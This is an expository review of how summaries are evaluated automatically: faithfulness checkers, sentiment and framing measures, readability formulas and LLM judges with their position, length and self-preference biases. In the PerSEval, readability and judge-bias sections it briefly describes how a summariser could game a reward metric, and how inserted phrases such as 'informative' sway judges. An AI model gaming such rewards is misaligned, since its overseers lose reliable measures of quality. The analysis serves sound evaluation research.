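Checkers scored about 10 points lower on average on summaries from the newest models than on those from the oldest. The oldest group supplied 2,166 of the 3,100 CNN/DailyMail test summaries, so an overall score mostly measures how checkers handle errors that newer models no longer make. Results were mixed on XSum, a news dataset whose summaries reword the source more. QAFactEval's score, for example, rose from 60.5 to 65.9, but many scores were low to begin with.

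Tang and colleagues attribute the fall to newer models making subtler errors than older ones, which made obvious mistakes such as repeating themselves. A checker's accuracy can then fall even if the checker hasn't changed. Suppose it catches 90% of obvious errors and 40% of subtle ones, and passes 80% of faithful summaries. If four errors in five are obvious, it catches 80% of all errors and its balanced accuracy is 80%. If only one in five is obvious, it catches 50% and its balanced accuracy drops to 65%. The better summariser may make far fewer errors overall, but a larger share of them get past the checker.

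Training data can add to the problem, because some checkers learn from artificial errors, which programmers make by altering faithful summaries with simple rules such as negating a sentence. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, found that these do not resemble the errors models make on XSum. B is the kind of error such rules produce. A strong summariser is more likely to write "The drug eased pain in older patients", which drops only "in some" and stays close to a true statement.

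The cutoff between passing and failing also has to suit the texts. Tang and colleagues found that the best cutoff was higher for CNN/DailyMail than for XSum with every metric they tuned. SummaC-ZS reached 64.0% on the newest CNN/DailyMail summaries with a cutoff chosen on labelled examples. *MiniCheck* reports that it reached only 51.1% on similar summaries with a fixed cutoff of 0.5, which a developer without labelled examples might use. Much of the difference probably comes from the cutoff.

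### Results on summaries from large language models

In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) tested checkers on summaries by ten large language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They ran five popular checkers on a large pool of summaries and chose passages for which the checkers often disagreed. Eleven annotators then marked the parts of the summaries that the source did not support. Most of the annotators were specialists in such errors. The best checker, GPT-4-Turbo, reached a balanced accuracy of 58%. Three versions of MiniCheck scored between 50% and 55%.

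These figures do not mean that checkers perform at chance on ordinary summaries, because the passages were chosen for having summaries that five checkers disagreed about. When checkers disagree about a summary, at least one of them is wrong, so this selection lowers the scores of those five. But GPT-4-Turbo and MiniCheck, which were not among the five, also did poorly, so the summaries themselves were also hard.

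A later prompting method called FaithJudge did much better on the same benchmark. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), GPT-4o reached 79.5% with it, compared with 56.3% in the original test, and o3-mini reached 84.0%. FaithJudge gives the judge examples that people have already annotated, so the gain depends on human work and may be smaller on unfamiliar material.

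Another approach is to combine several metrics. In *Faithfulness metric fusion*, Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025) trained a model to weight scores from language models, word overlap, embeddings and graphs of the relations in a text, so that the combined score would match human ratings. The correlation with human ratings rose from 0.659 to 0.795 for long answers to questions, but only from 0.578 to 0.581 for summaries of conversations, a difference too small to mean much with so few human judgements. The metrics may have missed the same errors, in which case no weighting could recover them.

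The same experiment gives some support for checking summaries in pieces. When a language model rated each point of a summary on a five-point scale and the researchers averaged the ratings, the correlation with human ratings was 0.465, compared with 0.164 when the model rated the whole summary at once. However, the human ratings were also averages over single points, which favoured the point-by-point method.

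Nguyen and colleagues compared checkers in 2026 and found none that was reliable across subjects. SummaC-Conv's rankings of summarisers had a Kendall's tau of 0.70 with human accuracy ratings on scientific papers and 0.65 on news, but 0.21 on government reports and 0 on patents. The patent test compared only six summarisers, so a few changes in rank would change the patent figure a lot. On scientific papers, SummaC-Conv did better than the best combination of language-model judges, which reached 0.40, so the newer kind of checker is not always the safer choice for long documents.

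### True statements that the source doesn't contain

Suppose a summariser writes, "The drug, which regulators approved in 2019, did not reduce deaths in older patients." The approval date is correct, but the source doesn't mention it. Researchers disagree about whether a checker should count this as an error.

Laban and colleagues treat a summary that adds a correct fact missing from the source as accurate but inconsistent, and their benchmark counts it as a failure. One reason for this strict rule is that earlier research had found that the information summarisers added was mostly wrong. A checker that has only the source also can't tell whether an added date is correct or invented. The rule therefore makes the task well defined and lets an editor trace every statement back to the article.

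Bao and colleagues object that readers often welcome useful background. They label an addition "benign" if the source doesn't support it but general knowledge, common sense or logic does. Whether such additions count as errors affects how models rank. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had clearly unwanted errors in 49% of its summaries, the fourth-lowest rate of the ten models. When questionable and benign additions were also counted, its rate rose to 84% and it fell to joint seventh, while GPT-3.5-Turbo moved from second place to first. These rates come from deliberately difficult passages, so they overstate how often the models err in normal use.

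The definition may also have lowered the checkers' scores on FaithBench. Bao and colleagues counted benign additions as acceptable when they tested checkers, so a strict entailment model that flagged a true approval date would have been marked wrong, even though the flag was correct under the model's own definition. Annotators also found the boundary difficult, with low agreement on benign and questionable cases.

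The strict rule is the better default for an automatic check because a "not in the source" flag doesn't mean the statement is false. A person, or a second program with access to other documents, can then decide whether to keep the statement. But if a developer treats every flag as a fault, summarisers will lose marks for explaining a technical term to a general reader.

### When every claim passes but the summary misleads

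Most faithfulness checks test only what a summary says, so they miss what it leaves out. "The drug eased pain in some people over 70" would get a perfect score from an ideal checker, even though it omits the main result, that the drug did not reduce deaths. Nguyen and colleagues found that patent summaries by BART and Pegasus left out key technical details or legal claims but still got high human ratings for accuracy. Benchmarks often don't count omissions as errors either. For AggreFact, Tang and colleagues relabelled summaries with omission errors as factually consistent, since they were testing only for false or unsupported content.

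Question-based metrics can also check for omissions by writing questions from the source and trying to answer them from the summary, as *QuestEval* describes. "What did the drug fail to reduce?" would have no answer in the pain-relief summary. A short summary has to leave most such questions unanswered, though, so the metric needs a good way to identify the important ones.

A strict enough checker should, however, catch lost hedges and stretched findings. "The drug eased pain" drops the words "in some", and "The drug does not reduce deaths" turns a result in people over 70 into a claim about everyone. These errors are easy to miss because the new sentences remain close to the source.

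In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the scientific texts they came from. They looked for conclusions broader than the original, such as a past-tense result about the study's participants rewritten as a general statement in the present tense, or a finding turned into a recommendation. Most of the models overgeneralised even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

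Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with human-written ones and found an odds ratio of 4.85 for broad generalisations (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). They describe the models' summaries as nearly five times more likely to contain them, but the ratio compares odds, not probabilities. If 20% of human summaries overgeneralised, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 55% of the models' summaries did, which is a large difference but less than three times as many. The models date from early 2025 or before, so current models may have different rates.

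Emphasis is even harder to check. A summary could open with "The drug eased pain in some people over 70" and end, after several details about the trial, with "It did not reduce deaths." Another could use the same sentences but put the result on deaths first. A reader who stopped after one sentence would get very different news from the two versions. If each sentence keeps its meaning in its new position, a metric that scores sentences separately and takes the average or minimum gives both versions the same score, because neither calculation depends on order.

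## Automatic measures of tone and of fit to the reader

A summary can pass a faithfulness check and still be wrong for its readers, like the sensational C ("Shocking failure: drug leaves older patients to die") or the jargon-heavy D ("No all-cause mortality benefit in the geriatric cohort"). Researchers usually measure tone with sentiment classifiers and audience fit with readability formulas.

### Comparing the sentiment of source and summary

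The usual way to measure a change of tone is to classify the source, classify the summary, and compare the two labels. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, did this for summaries by six language models. They had another model, GPT-4o-mini, label every source and every summary as positive, negative or neutral, and then calculated:

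framing change = summaries whose label differs from their source's label / all summaries

Whether the method flags C depends on how the classifier labels the source, which reports one disappointing result and one partly good one. If the source is labeled neutral, the method flags C for changing the tone from neutral to negative. But the classifier might label the source negative because of the phrase "did not reduce deaths", and then C would pass. A is worded as plainly as the source, but the classifier might label it negative too, because it mentions deaths and leaves out the pain relief. A and C would then get the same result, because a three-way label doesn't separate bad news from heated wording.

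A numerical score would help here. Suppose a classifier rates texts from −1 to 1 and gives the source −0.3, A −0.4 and C −0.9 (invented figures). C is then 0.6 away from the source and A only 0.1.

### What a sentiment score misses

Sentiment is only one part of tone. *FrameRef* (2026), a dataset of claims restated in different ways, defines framing as changes in presentation that affect how people respond but leave the underlying content the same. Many of these changes hardly affect the sentiment score.

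Tone classifiers can miss irony. In the headline "Great news for the over-70s: the drug did not reduce deaths", readers would not take "great news" literally. A classifier that weighs positive words against negative ones could still label the headline neutral, which might match the source's tone.

A sentiment label also doesn't show whether the wording is proportionate to the facts. "Shocking" could be a fair word for a drug that killed hundreds of patients, but it is too strong for one that didn't help patients live longer, and both reports would get the same negative label.

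A headline's grammatical subject can also assign blame. Headline C makes the drug the subject of "leaves", as if it had abandoned the patients. "Doctors leave older patients to die on failed drug" would blame the doctors, and "Older patients die despite new drug" blames nobody. All three headlines are negative, so they would probably get similar sentiment scores.

The comparison also picks up changes that aren't strictly framing. If a summary of a product review leaves out the complaint about the battery, it is more positive than the review because its content has changed, even if every remaining word is neutral.

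### How often summaries change the sentiment

Alessa and colleagues used 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the broadcasters NPR and CNN. The table shows the percentage of summaries whose label differed from the source's. The first four rows come from an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, and the next two from the researchers' replies to peer reviewers.

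| | Reviews | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0 | 24.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9 | 22.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5 | 21.9 |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.8 | 45.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26.5 | 41.9 |
| Average | 22.4 | 30.5 |

The published paper gives an overall rate of 26.42%, the average of both columns. Two popular accounts, UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* and Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, give 26.5% as the rate for reviews, but the average for reviews alone is 22.4%. All six models are small or old by current standards, and the reviews were unusually long, which leaves more room for mixed opinions.

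Most changes were mild. For the first four models, which have a detailed breakdown, 1.6% to 4.0% of review summaries switched from positive to negative or the reverse. The most common change, from positive to neutral, affected 6% to 7% of summaries by three of the models and 21% of those by Phi-3-mini. About 4% of each model's summaries moved into the positive class.

Upward and downward shifts were nearly equal for GPT-3.5-turbo and the two Llama models, and Phi-3-mini's were mostly downward, so these figures don't show a general tendency to flatter products. *Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026), by contrast, describes a positivity bias in AI-generated summaries of consumer reviews. The results may differ because of the models or the material, since summarizing many reviews together involves different choices from summarizing one.

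Classifier errors could account for some of the changes. To validate GPT-4o-mini, Alessa and colleagues had it guess the star ratings of 500 Amazon reviews and grouped the stars into negative, neutral and positive. It matched the customer's own rating 92% of the time. Suppose it mislabels 8% of sources and 8% of summaries, and the errors are independent. Even if no summary changed the sentiment, one label would be right and the other wrong in

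2 × 0.92 × 0.08 = 0.147

or about 15% of cases. The two Llama models scored 14.5% and 14.9% on reviews. The true share of false alarms is probably lower, because a confusing review tends to produce a confusing summary and the classifier may mislabel both in the same way. Customers also sometimes give stars that don't match their words. Still, a rate near 15% is weak evidence that a model distorts tone. The validation also covered only reviews, although the rates were higher for interviews.

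An example from the earlier version shows how hard the labels are to interpret. A customer praises a tablet's apps and speed, complains about its storage, speakers and battery, and concludes, "I am returning the tablet." GPT-3.5-turbo's summary mentions the good points and the faults, and ends with the return. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, so the summary counts as changing the framing. But the customer did send the tablet back, and a shopper could reasonably prefer the summary's negative verdict.

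One peer reviewer objected that choosing emphasis or adjusting tone can be reasonable editorial judgement, and that the study had no human-written summaries for comparison. Alessa and colleagues replied that a review summary should keep the customer's opinion, and that human summarisers aren't a realistic alternative at the scale at which companies use these models. The first reply is convincing for reviews, but the second doesn't remove the need for a human baseline, which would also show how many changes the classifier detects when careful people write the summaries.

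### Measuring emphasis

The same study also measures emphasis, which sentence-by-sentence faithfulness checks mostly ignore. Alessa and colleagues split each source into three equal parts and compared the embedding of each part with that of the summary. They counted a summary as favouring the opening if its cosine similarity to the first part exceeded its similarity to the middle part by more than 0.05. Across all six models, 10.12% of summaries met this condition.

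This measures which part of the source a summary draws on, but not the order in which the summary presents that material. Favouring the opening is often correct in news, where reporters put the main facts first. Alessa and colleagues argued that all parts of an interview are equally valid, but the paper's senior reviewer replied that summarising an interview would then be pointless.

Attempts to preserve the sentiment had little effect. When the researchers told Llama-3-8B not to alter it, the share of interview summaries that changed the sentiment fell from 21.9% to 21.0%, but the share of review summaries that did so rose from 14.5% to 15.2%. The best method for reviews, which made negative words less likely as the model wrote, lowered that share from 14.5% to 13.6% but raised the share of summaries that favoured the opening from 7.0% to 18.4%. Suppressing negative words is also a doubtful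 remedy because an accurate summary of a critical review needs them.

### Does a change of tone affect what readers do?

Alessa and colleagues also ran an experiment with 70 people, who read either original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios or language-model summaries of those reviews. The researchers chose summaries that had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. People who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the reviews. The summary readers were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

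The paper's abstract describes the summary readers as "32% more likely" to buy, but the gap is 32 percentage points, which makes them about 60% more likely in relative terms. The reported chi-squared statistic, 78, is larger than 70, the maximum possible if each person counted once in a two-by-two table, so the test must have counted individual purchase decisions. Several decisions by one person aren't independent, so the test probably overstates the certainty of the result, although the gap is large.

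The design doesn't isolate tone as the cause, because the summaries were also shorter than the reviews and could leave out faults that would have put a buyer off. A third group could have read summaries that kept the original sentiment. If that group had also said yes 84% of the time, brevity would be a better explanation than tone. Even a lower rate could be due to differences in which facts the summaries left out, as well as in their wording.

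The selection of examples also limits how far the 84% applies to ordinary summaries. If 4% of review summaries turn positive, and each raises purchases by 32 percentage points, the average effect over all summaries is about 1.3 points. The more common shift from positive to neutral might reduce purchases, but the experiment didn't test it.

*When AI Disclosure Backfires* reports a field experiment that separates more of the possible causes. From November 2024 to August 2025, shoppers on an Asian car marketplace saw either no review summary or one of six versions. Each version had either balanced or only positive content, and one of three source labels (none, human editor or AI). This design can distinguish the effect of the label from that of the content. However, a summary with only positive points also omits the drawbacks, so tone and information still change together. A cleaner test would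 keep every claim and change only the wording, as *FrameRef* does when it restates a claim.

### Readability formulas

For audience fit, many researchers use a formula that estimates how difficult a text is to read. The best known is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which J. Peter Kincaid and colleagues developed for the US Navy in 1975. It expresses difficulty as a US school grade:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

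A has 11 words and 15 syllables in one sentence, so its grade is 0.39 × 11 + 11.8 × 15/11 − 15.59, or 4.8. The other texts give:

| | Summary | Words | Syllables | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | True and clear | 11 | 15 | 4.8 |
| B | False | 8 | 11 | 3.8 |
| C | Sensational | 8 | 12 | 5.2 |
| D | True but full of jargon | 8 | 18 | 14.1 |
| | Reference summary | 9 | 12 | 3.7 |

The formula correctly gives D by far the highest grade, but it gives the false summary the lowest grade of the four candidates. The reference scores slightly lower still because it contains "not", a short word that reduces the average number of syllables per word. The formula therefore doesn't favour falsehood, but it can't help an editor detect it.

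D's grade also depends on how hyphenated words are counted. The table counts "all-cause" as one word. Counting it as two, as in the ROUGE calculations, gives D nine words and lowers its grade to 11.5. Such differences matter less in longer texts, which suit the formula better, but they make grades for single headlines unreliable.

Long words and long sentences are only rough signs of difficulty. "The arm had no OS gain" means that a group of patients in a trial did not live longer ("arm" is a trial group and "OS" is overall survival). Most newspaper readers would not understand it, yet its six words and seven syllables give it a grade of 0.5, lower than anything in the table. Shuffling the words of A into nonsense would leave its grade at 4.8.

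A program trained to lower the grade could easily do so without helping readers. Splitting A into "Older patients took the drug. They died as often as others" lowers the grade from 4.8 to 2.6, although the words are almost the same. That change is harmless, but the broken fragments that Paulus and colleagues got from ROUGE training would also shorten the average sentence. Deleting a necessary explanation can lower the grade too.

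### Testing metrics on plain-language summaries

Medical research is a common test case, because patients often need versions of papers that they can understand. In the BioLaySumm shared tasks, teams build programs that summarise biomedical papers for lay readers. The organisers rank the programs with automatic scores for relevance, readability (including Flesch-Kincaid) and factuality. Using several scores makes it harder to win with short, empty sentences, but teams can still game each score in a different way.

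APPLS, by Guo and colleagues, tests metrics by altering plain-language summaries in controlled ways and checking whether each metric's score changes as it should. Some alterations affect how simple the language is, while others damage the information, coherence or faithfulness. The researchers found that existing metrics' scores didn't consistently reflect simplification.

One test in APPLS makes a summary false by swapping names in it, such as one drug for another. *PlainQAFact* (2025) reuses this test on biomedical summaries and reports the area under the curve, which is the probability that a scorer ranks a randomly chosen intact summary above a randomly chosen altered one. Chance is 50%. A scorer using GPT-4o reached 98.4%, while one using Llama 3.1 reached 65.7%. Swapped names are fairly obvious errors, so the higher figure doesn't mean that the scorer would catch a subtler error, such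 as a missing "in some".

Plain-language summaries are also harder to check for faithfulness, because good ones contain explanations that aren't in the source, such as a definition of "all-cause mortality". PlainQAFact, a question-based metric, retrieves outside text to check these additions.

Extra explanation can also lower a score simply by making the summary longer. *Information Satisfaction* lengthened the prose of summaries and recorded how the metrics common in 2026 responded. ROUGE, BERTScore and almost all the others fell steadily as the text grew, with a correlation of −1.0 between length and score. The few exceptions included persona precision, a score that a language model gives with a particular reader in mind. That is encouraging, but a program that gave every summary the same number would also pass this test, so the score still has to agree with real readers.

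The researchers also added unrelated sentences, which any reader would find unhelpful. ROUGE scores fell, as they should, but the metrics that people most often recommend as "content-aware" replacements for ROUGE were the least reliable at detecting the additions. A metric can therefore measure one part of audience fit well and another poorly.

Language models can judge clarity directly, but their ratings depend on the prompt. Nguyen and colleagues asked their judges, "Is the summary reader-friendly?", without specifying a reader. A model that can interpret the term "geriatric cohort" could reasonably give D a high mark. Naming the audience in the prompt would at least make the question answerable.

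### Why one score can't serve two audiences

General readers ranked the four summaries A, D, C, B in the earlier example. Hospital doctors might prefer D's exact terms and rank them D, A, C, B. The two panels disagree only about A and D, but a metric that gives each summary a single score can't match both panels. If it matches the general readers, its tau is 1 with them and 0.67 with the doctors, for an average of 0.83.

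A metric that gave A and D the same score would do better in this test, with a tau of 0.91 for each panel, using the version of the formula that allows for ties. Averaging the results therefore favors a metric that ignores the difference between the audiences, even though it couldn't help an editor choose between A and D.

Averaging the ratings has a similar problem, because the result depends on who is on the panel. Suppose general readers give A a 6 and D a 2 on a seven-point scale, while doctors give A a 4 and D a 6. If the panel has equal numbers of each, A averages 5 and D averages 4, so a program that selects the highest average would send A to everyone, including the doctors who prefer D. If doctors outnumbered general readers four to one, the averages would be 4.4 for A and 5.2 for D, and everyone would get D.

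Personalised summarisers try to avoid this by writing different summaries for different people. Evaluating them requires at least two readers for the same source, because the score of a single summary can't show whether the program adapted to anyone. *PerSEval* (2024) proposes a metric for this, and recommends it where quality depends on a user's past preferences and standard accuracy measures for tasks that don't need personalisation. It also discusses P-Accuracy, an earlier measure that lowers a summariser's accuracy score for failing to personalise.

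The case for PerSEval depends partly on how well it agrees with people, and the evidence for that agreement is limited. The researchers tried only one way of estimating a human version of the score, which used ROUGE-L to measure distance. ROUGE-L penalises paraphrase, so two summaries that give the same information in different words could look like adaptation to different readers. The paper suggests PerSEval as a possible training objective for personalised summarisers. If the distance measure had this flaw, a summariser could raise its reward by varying its wording for each reader without changing what any of them learned.

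## Language models as judges of summaries

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score or compare texts. It doesn't need a reference summary, and it can apply any criterion a developer can put into words, whereas sentiment classifiers and readability formulas each measure one fixed property of a text.

### How a judge produces a score

Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, introduced a judge that works in three steps:

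1. The prompt describes the task and defines one quality, such as coherence, on a scale of 1 to 5. The model then writes its own list of evaluation steps, such as identifying the article's main points and checking whether the summary presents them in a logical order.
2. The model receives the instructions, the steps, the source and the summary, followed by a form with a blank for the mark.
3. The program averages the possible marks, weighting each by the probability that the model would write it:

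score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + 3 × p(3) + 4 × p(4) + 5 × p(5)

Scores are weighted by probability because models usually answer in whole numbers and often favour one of them, which produces many ties. If a model judging accuracy reads B, the false summary of the drug trial, and its probabilities are 0.7 for a 1, 0.2 for a 2 and 0.1 for a 3, the weighted score is 1.4. GPT-4's probabilities were not available, so Liu, Iter and colleagues asked it 20 times and used the share of each answer as its probability.

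On single SummEval summaries, GPT-4's scores had an average Spearman correlation of 0.514 with the experts' scores, compared with 0.165 for ROUGE-L and 0.225 for BERTScore. The best earlier metric, a smaller model trained to evaluate text, reached 0.474, so most of the gain over ROUGE didn't require a large model. The weighting raised GPT-4's Spearman correlation only from 0.502 to 0.514, and it lowered Kendall's tau from 0.446 to 0.418. Liu, Iter and colleagues attribute the lower tau to how the statistic treats ties, which can favour a judge that gives many summaries the same mark.

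A pairwise judge sees two summaries and picks one. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), for example, gives GPT-4o a prompt listing relevance, coherence, consistency and fluency, and has it name the better summary with a single character. As with human choices, the answer doesn't include a reason. Nguyen and colleagues ask their judges for marks and a sentence or two of explanation citing evidence from the summary. An editor can check that evidence, but the explanation may not be what produced the mark.

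### The four drug-trial summaries

Suppose a prompt says that the readers are newspaper readers with no medical training, and asks for a mark from 1 to 5 on each of four criteria. A good judge might give these marks:

| | Summary | Accuracy | Coverage | Tone | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | True and clear | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| B | False | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| C | Sensational | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
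| D | True but full of jargon | 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

B should lose points on accuracy for the missing "not", and C should lose fewer for suggesting that the drug abandoned its patients. Every summary should lose points on coverage because none mentions the pain relief, and B also omits the main result. The phrases "shocking" and "leaves older patients to die" should lower the tone score. D should lose points on clarity for its jargon, but only because the prompt specifies the readers.

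Many prompts leave out tone. G-Eval used SummEval's criteria of coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, while Nguyen and colleagues asked about clarity, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. With either prompt, C could lose marks for what it implies but not directly for its sensational wording.

Averaging the four marks gives A 4.5, D 3.75, B 3.0 and C 2.5, so the false summary still scores higher than the sensational one. A developer can avoid this by requiring a minimum mark for accuracy before the other marks count.

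A judge's marks for different qualities may also overlap. *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 took off marks for reasons unrelated to the quality they were supposed to rate. An illustration in the G-Eval paper shows why this is hard to spot. In the summary of a football report, Paul Merson comes on with seven minutes left, but in the report it was Andros Townsend. The judge gave the summary 2.59 for coherence, and a reader can't tell from the number whether the error lowered it.

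### Fourteen metrics on seven datasets

The 2026 comparison by Nguyen and colleagues covers news, scientific papers, government reports, Reddit posts and patents. The researchers tested three open-weight models as judges, alone and as a panel: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B and the 32-billion-parameter Linkbricks-V6. They combined the panel's marks by averaging, by majority vote (with the median if all three differed), or by having a fourth model, Phi-4, decide based on the marks and explanations.

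The table shows the older metrics' highest Kendall's tau with human ratings and the highest from the six ways of using the judges.

| Texts | Quality | Older metrics | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| News (SummEval) | Accuracy | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| | Coverage | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| | Coherence | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| | Fluency | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| News (XSum) | Accuracy | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| News (CNN/DailyMail) | Accuracy | 0.57 | 0.65 |
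| Reddit posts | Accuracy | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| | Coverage | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| | Coherence | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Scientific papers | Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| | Coverage | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Government reports | Accuracy | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| | Coverage | 0.58 | 0.02 |

The judges did best on language quality and on the accuracy of news summaries. SummaC, the entailment checker, did better than the judges on the accuracy of summaries of scientific papers, and the judges' scores for how well summaries covered government reports had almost no relation to the human ratings. Rows from different datasets aren't comparable. The XSum and CNN/DailyMail sets each contain output from only one summariser, so their figures must come from comparing individual summaries, which is harder than ranking summarisers.

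Picking the best result for each cell inflates the scores in both columns. On SummEval, the best older metric for coverage and coherence was the Dale-Chall readability formula, which is based on sentence length and unfamiliar words and ignores the source. It can hardly have measured coverage, and its success probably reflects a coincidence among the systems tested.

The panels were also less dominant than the paper suggests. Linkbricks-V6 alone scored 0.85 for coverage and 0.76 for coherence on SummEval, while the best panel scored 0.76 and 0.57. Adding two weaker judges to a strong one can make the result worse.

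The highest figures come from the smallest test, on patents, where two panels reached a tau of 1.0 for accuracy, meaning they ranked the summarisers exactly as people did. Nguyen and colleagues list six patent summarisers, but the results also include values of 0.80 and 0.40, which are possible with five summarisers (ten pairs) but, without ties, not with six (15 pairs). A random ranking of five has a 1 in 60 chance of matching the human ranking or exactly reversing it, so a perfect score is some evidence of agreement, but a single swapped pair would reduce it to 0.80. ROUGE-1 scored 0.80 on the same test, and the majority vote of the same three judges scored 0.60. The paper reports an improvement of 1.00 over older metrics only because its comparison leaves their patent results blank and in effect counts them as zero.

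The researchers attribute the judges' failures on scientific papers and government reports to length, which they list as about 27,000 words per document. But the same table lists an average of 105 words for XSum summaries, which are single sentences, so the figures are probably character counts. If so, the documents are around 4,500 words long, and length is a less convincing explanation.

### Order of presentation

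The order in which a pairwise judge reads two summaries can affect its choice. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured this by having models judge 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. The two verdicts were inconsistent in 76.2% of cases for Llama3-8B, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. On one set of long texts in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o-mini chose the same position in both orders for 78.7% of pairs.

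Stronger models tend to show less position bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) used chat answers to measure how far a judge's share of wins for one position departs from one half. The difference was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which therefore favoured one position in about 69% of comparisons. However, because this is a net figure, a judge that wrongly picked the first text in half of the close cases and the second in the other half would score zero.

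In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had nine judge models with roughly 1 to 12 billion parameters compare human and machine summaries in both orders. The larger judges tended to choose the second summary and the smaller ones the first. Order mattered more when the two summaries were similar. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found the same pattern with texts that teachers had compared for how easily students could understand them. This is a problem for best-of-n sampling, where the candidates come from one model and are often similar.

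Many researchers randomise the order, which stops either system from benefiting overall but leaves the single verdicts unreliable. Suppose order alone decides 40% of pairs, and a new summariser deserves to win 80% of the rest. With random order, its win rate will be about

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68

If the judge sees every pair in both orders, the 40% show up as contradictions, and the developer can count them as ties.

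*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) shows how judging a pair in both orders can separate quality from position. The method assumes that position shifts the log-odds of a choice by the same amount in either direction, so averaging the log-odds from the two orders cancels the shift. If a judge favours A over D by 9 to 1 when A comes first and by 1 to 1 when D does, the corrected odds are √(9 × 1), or 3 to 1. Nobody could tell from one order alone how much of the 9 to 1 was due to quality.

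A judge can be consistent and still be wrong. A judge that always picked the longer text would be perfectly consistent when the order of the two texts was swapped, even if the shorter one was better. *Pair Difficulty Matters* found that consistency after swapping did not track agreement with the teachers.

### Length

Longer summaries often contain more information, so a model can learn to treat length itself as a sign of quality. *Reliability without Validity* measures length bias as the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict. A correct preference can produce the same correlation, since adding the pain relief to summary A makes it both longer and better.

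A more direct test is to add words to a summary without adding information. If A becomes "Older patients who took the drug died as often as others, and this was the result for older patients who took it", its mark should stay the same or fall. Developers can also hold length constant. Fang and colleagues did this by asking the models for about 100 words and keeping only human summaries of 95 to 105 words. That filter left 562 of 4,000 articles, so the results apply to a narrow range.

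### Preference for machine-written style

A judge may give high marks to wording it would be likely to produce itself. Liu, Iter and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored summaries by GPT-3.5 above those by freelance writers, even for articles where people preferred the freelancers' version. However, people agreed very little in their preferences, with an agreement score of only 0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

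Fang and colleagues collected over 94,000 judgements and found that their language-model judges rarely chose the human summary. Most judges favoured the machine summary more strongly when it shared less wording with the human one, even if a model with only 1 billion parameters had written it. The study has no human ratings of these summaries, so the judges may sometimes have been right to prefer the machine summary. CNN/DailyMail made up half of the datasets, and SummEval's experts rated its human-written summaries below the first three sentences of the article.

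*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite with stronger judges. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, summarised texts from five datasets and then ranked the results alongside a human summary. The researchers hid who wrote each summary, randomised the order and ignored each model's judgement of its own work. The human summaries beat each model's in 70% to 95% of comparisons. Language models therefore do not always prefer machine-written text, although the two studies used different judges and texts.

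Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues also measured self-preference by adding each model's verdicts on its own summaries back into the averages. On coherence, the human summaries' lead of 0.02 points over GPT-5.4 became a deficit of 0.13. They conclude that self-preference matters mainly where margins are narrow, because the human lead reversed only on coherence and conciseness. But the largest shift was in faithfulness, where the human lead over Claude fell from 0.49 to 0.26. Claude was only one of five judges, so to move the average by 0.23, its verdict must have been about 1.15 points more favourable to its own summaries than the other judges' verdicts, on a five-point scale. Some of that difference could come from Claude scoring generously in general rather than from self-preference.

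A model can also rate its own work highly simply because it is a poor judge. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) reports that CodeLlama 7B rated its own descriptions of code 1.14 points higher than people did. The researchers did not attribute this to self-preference, because the weak judges behaved much the same whoever had written the text.

Excluding a model's verdicts on its own summaries is an easy remedy, but it doesn't remove a preference that all the judges share. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues found that the models' summaries were similar in style, with less varied vocabulary and simpler sentences than the human summaries.

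### Confident wording and labels

A language model judging summaries can favour a confident claim over a better-supported one. "The trial conclusively showed that the drug eases pain" sounds better informed than "The drug eased pain in some", although only the second is faithful. This bias may come from people, since Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, list authoritative tone among the features that consistently win human approval in training data. Fang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges showed a bias towards authority and overlooked factual errors, and others in which inserting a short phrase such as "informative" influenced their verdicts.

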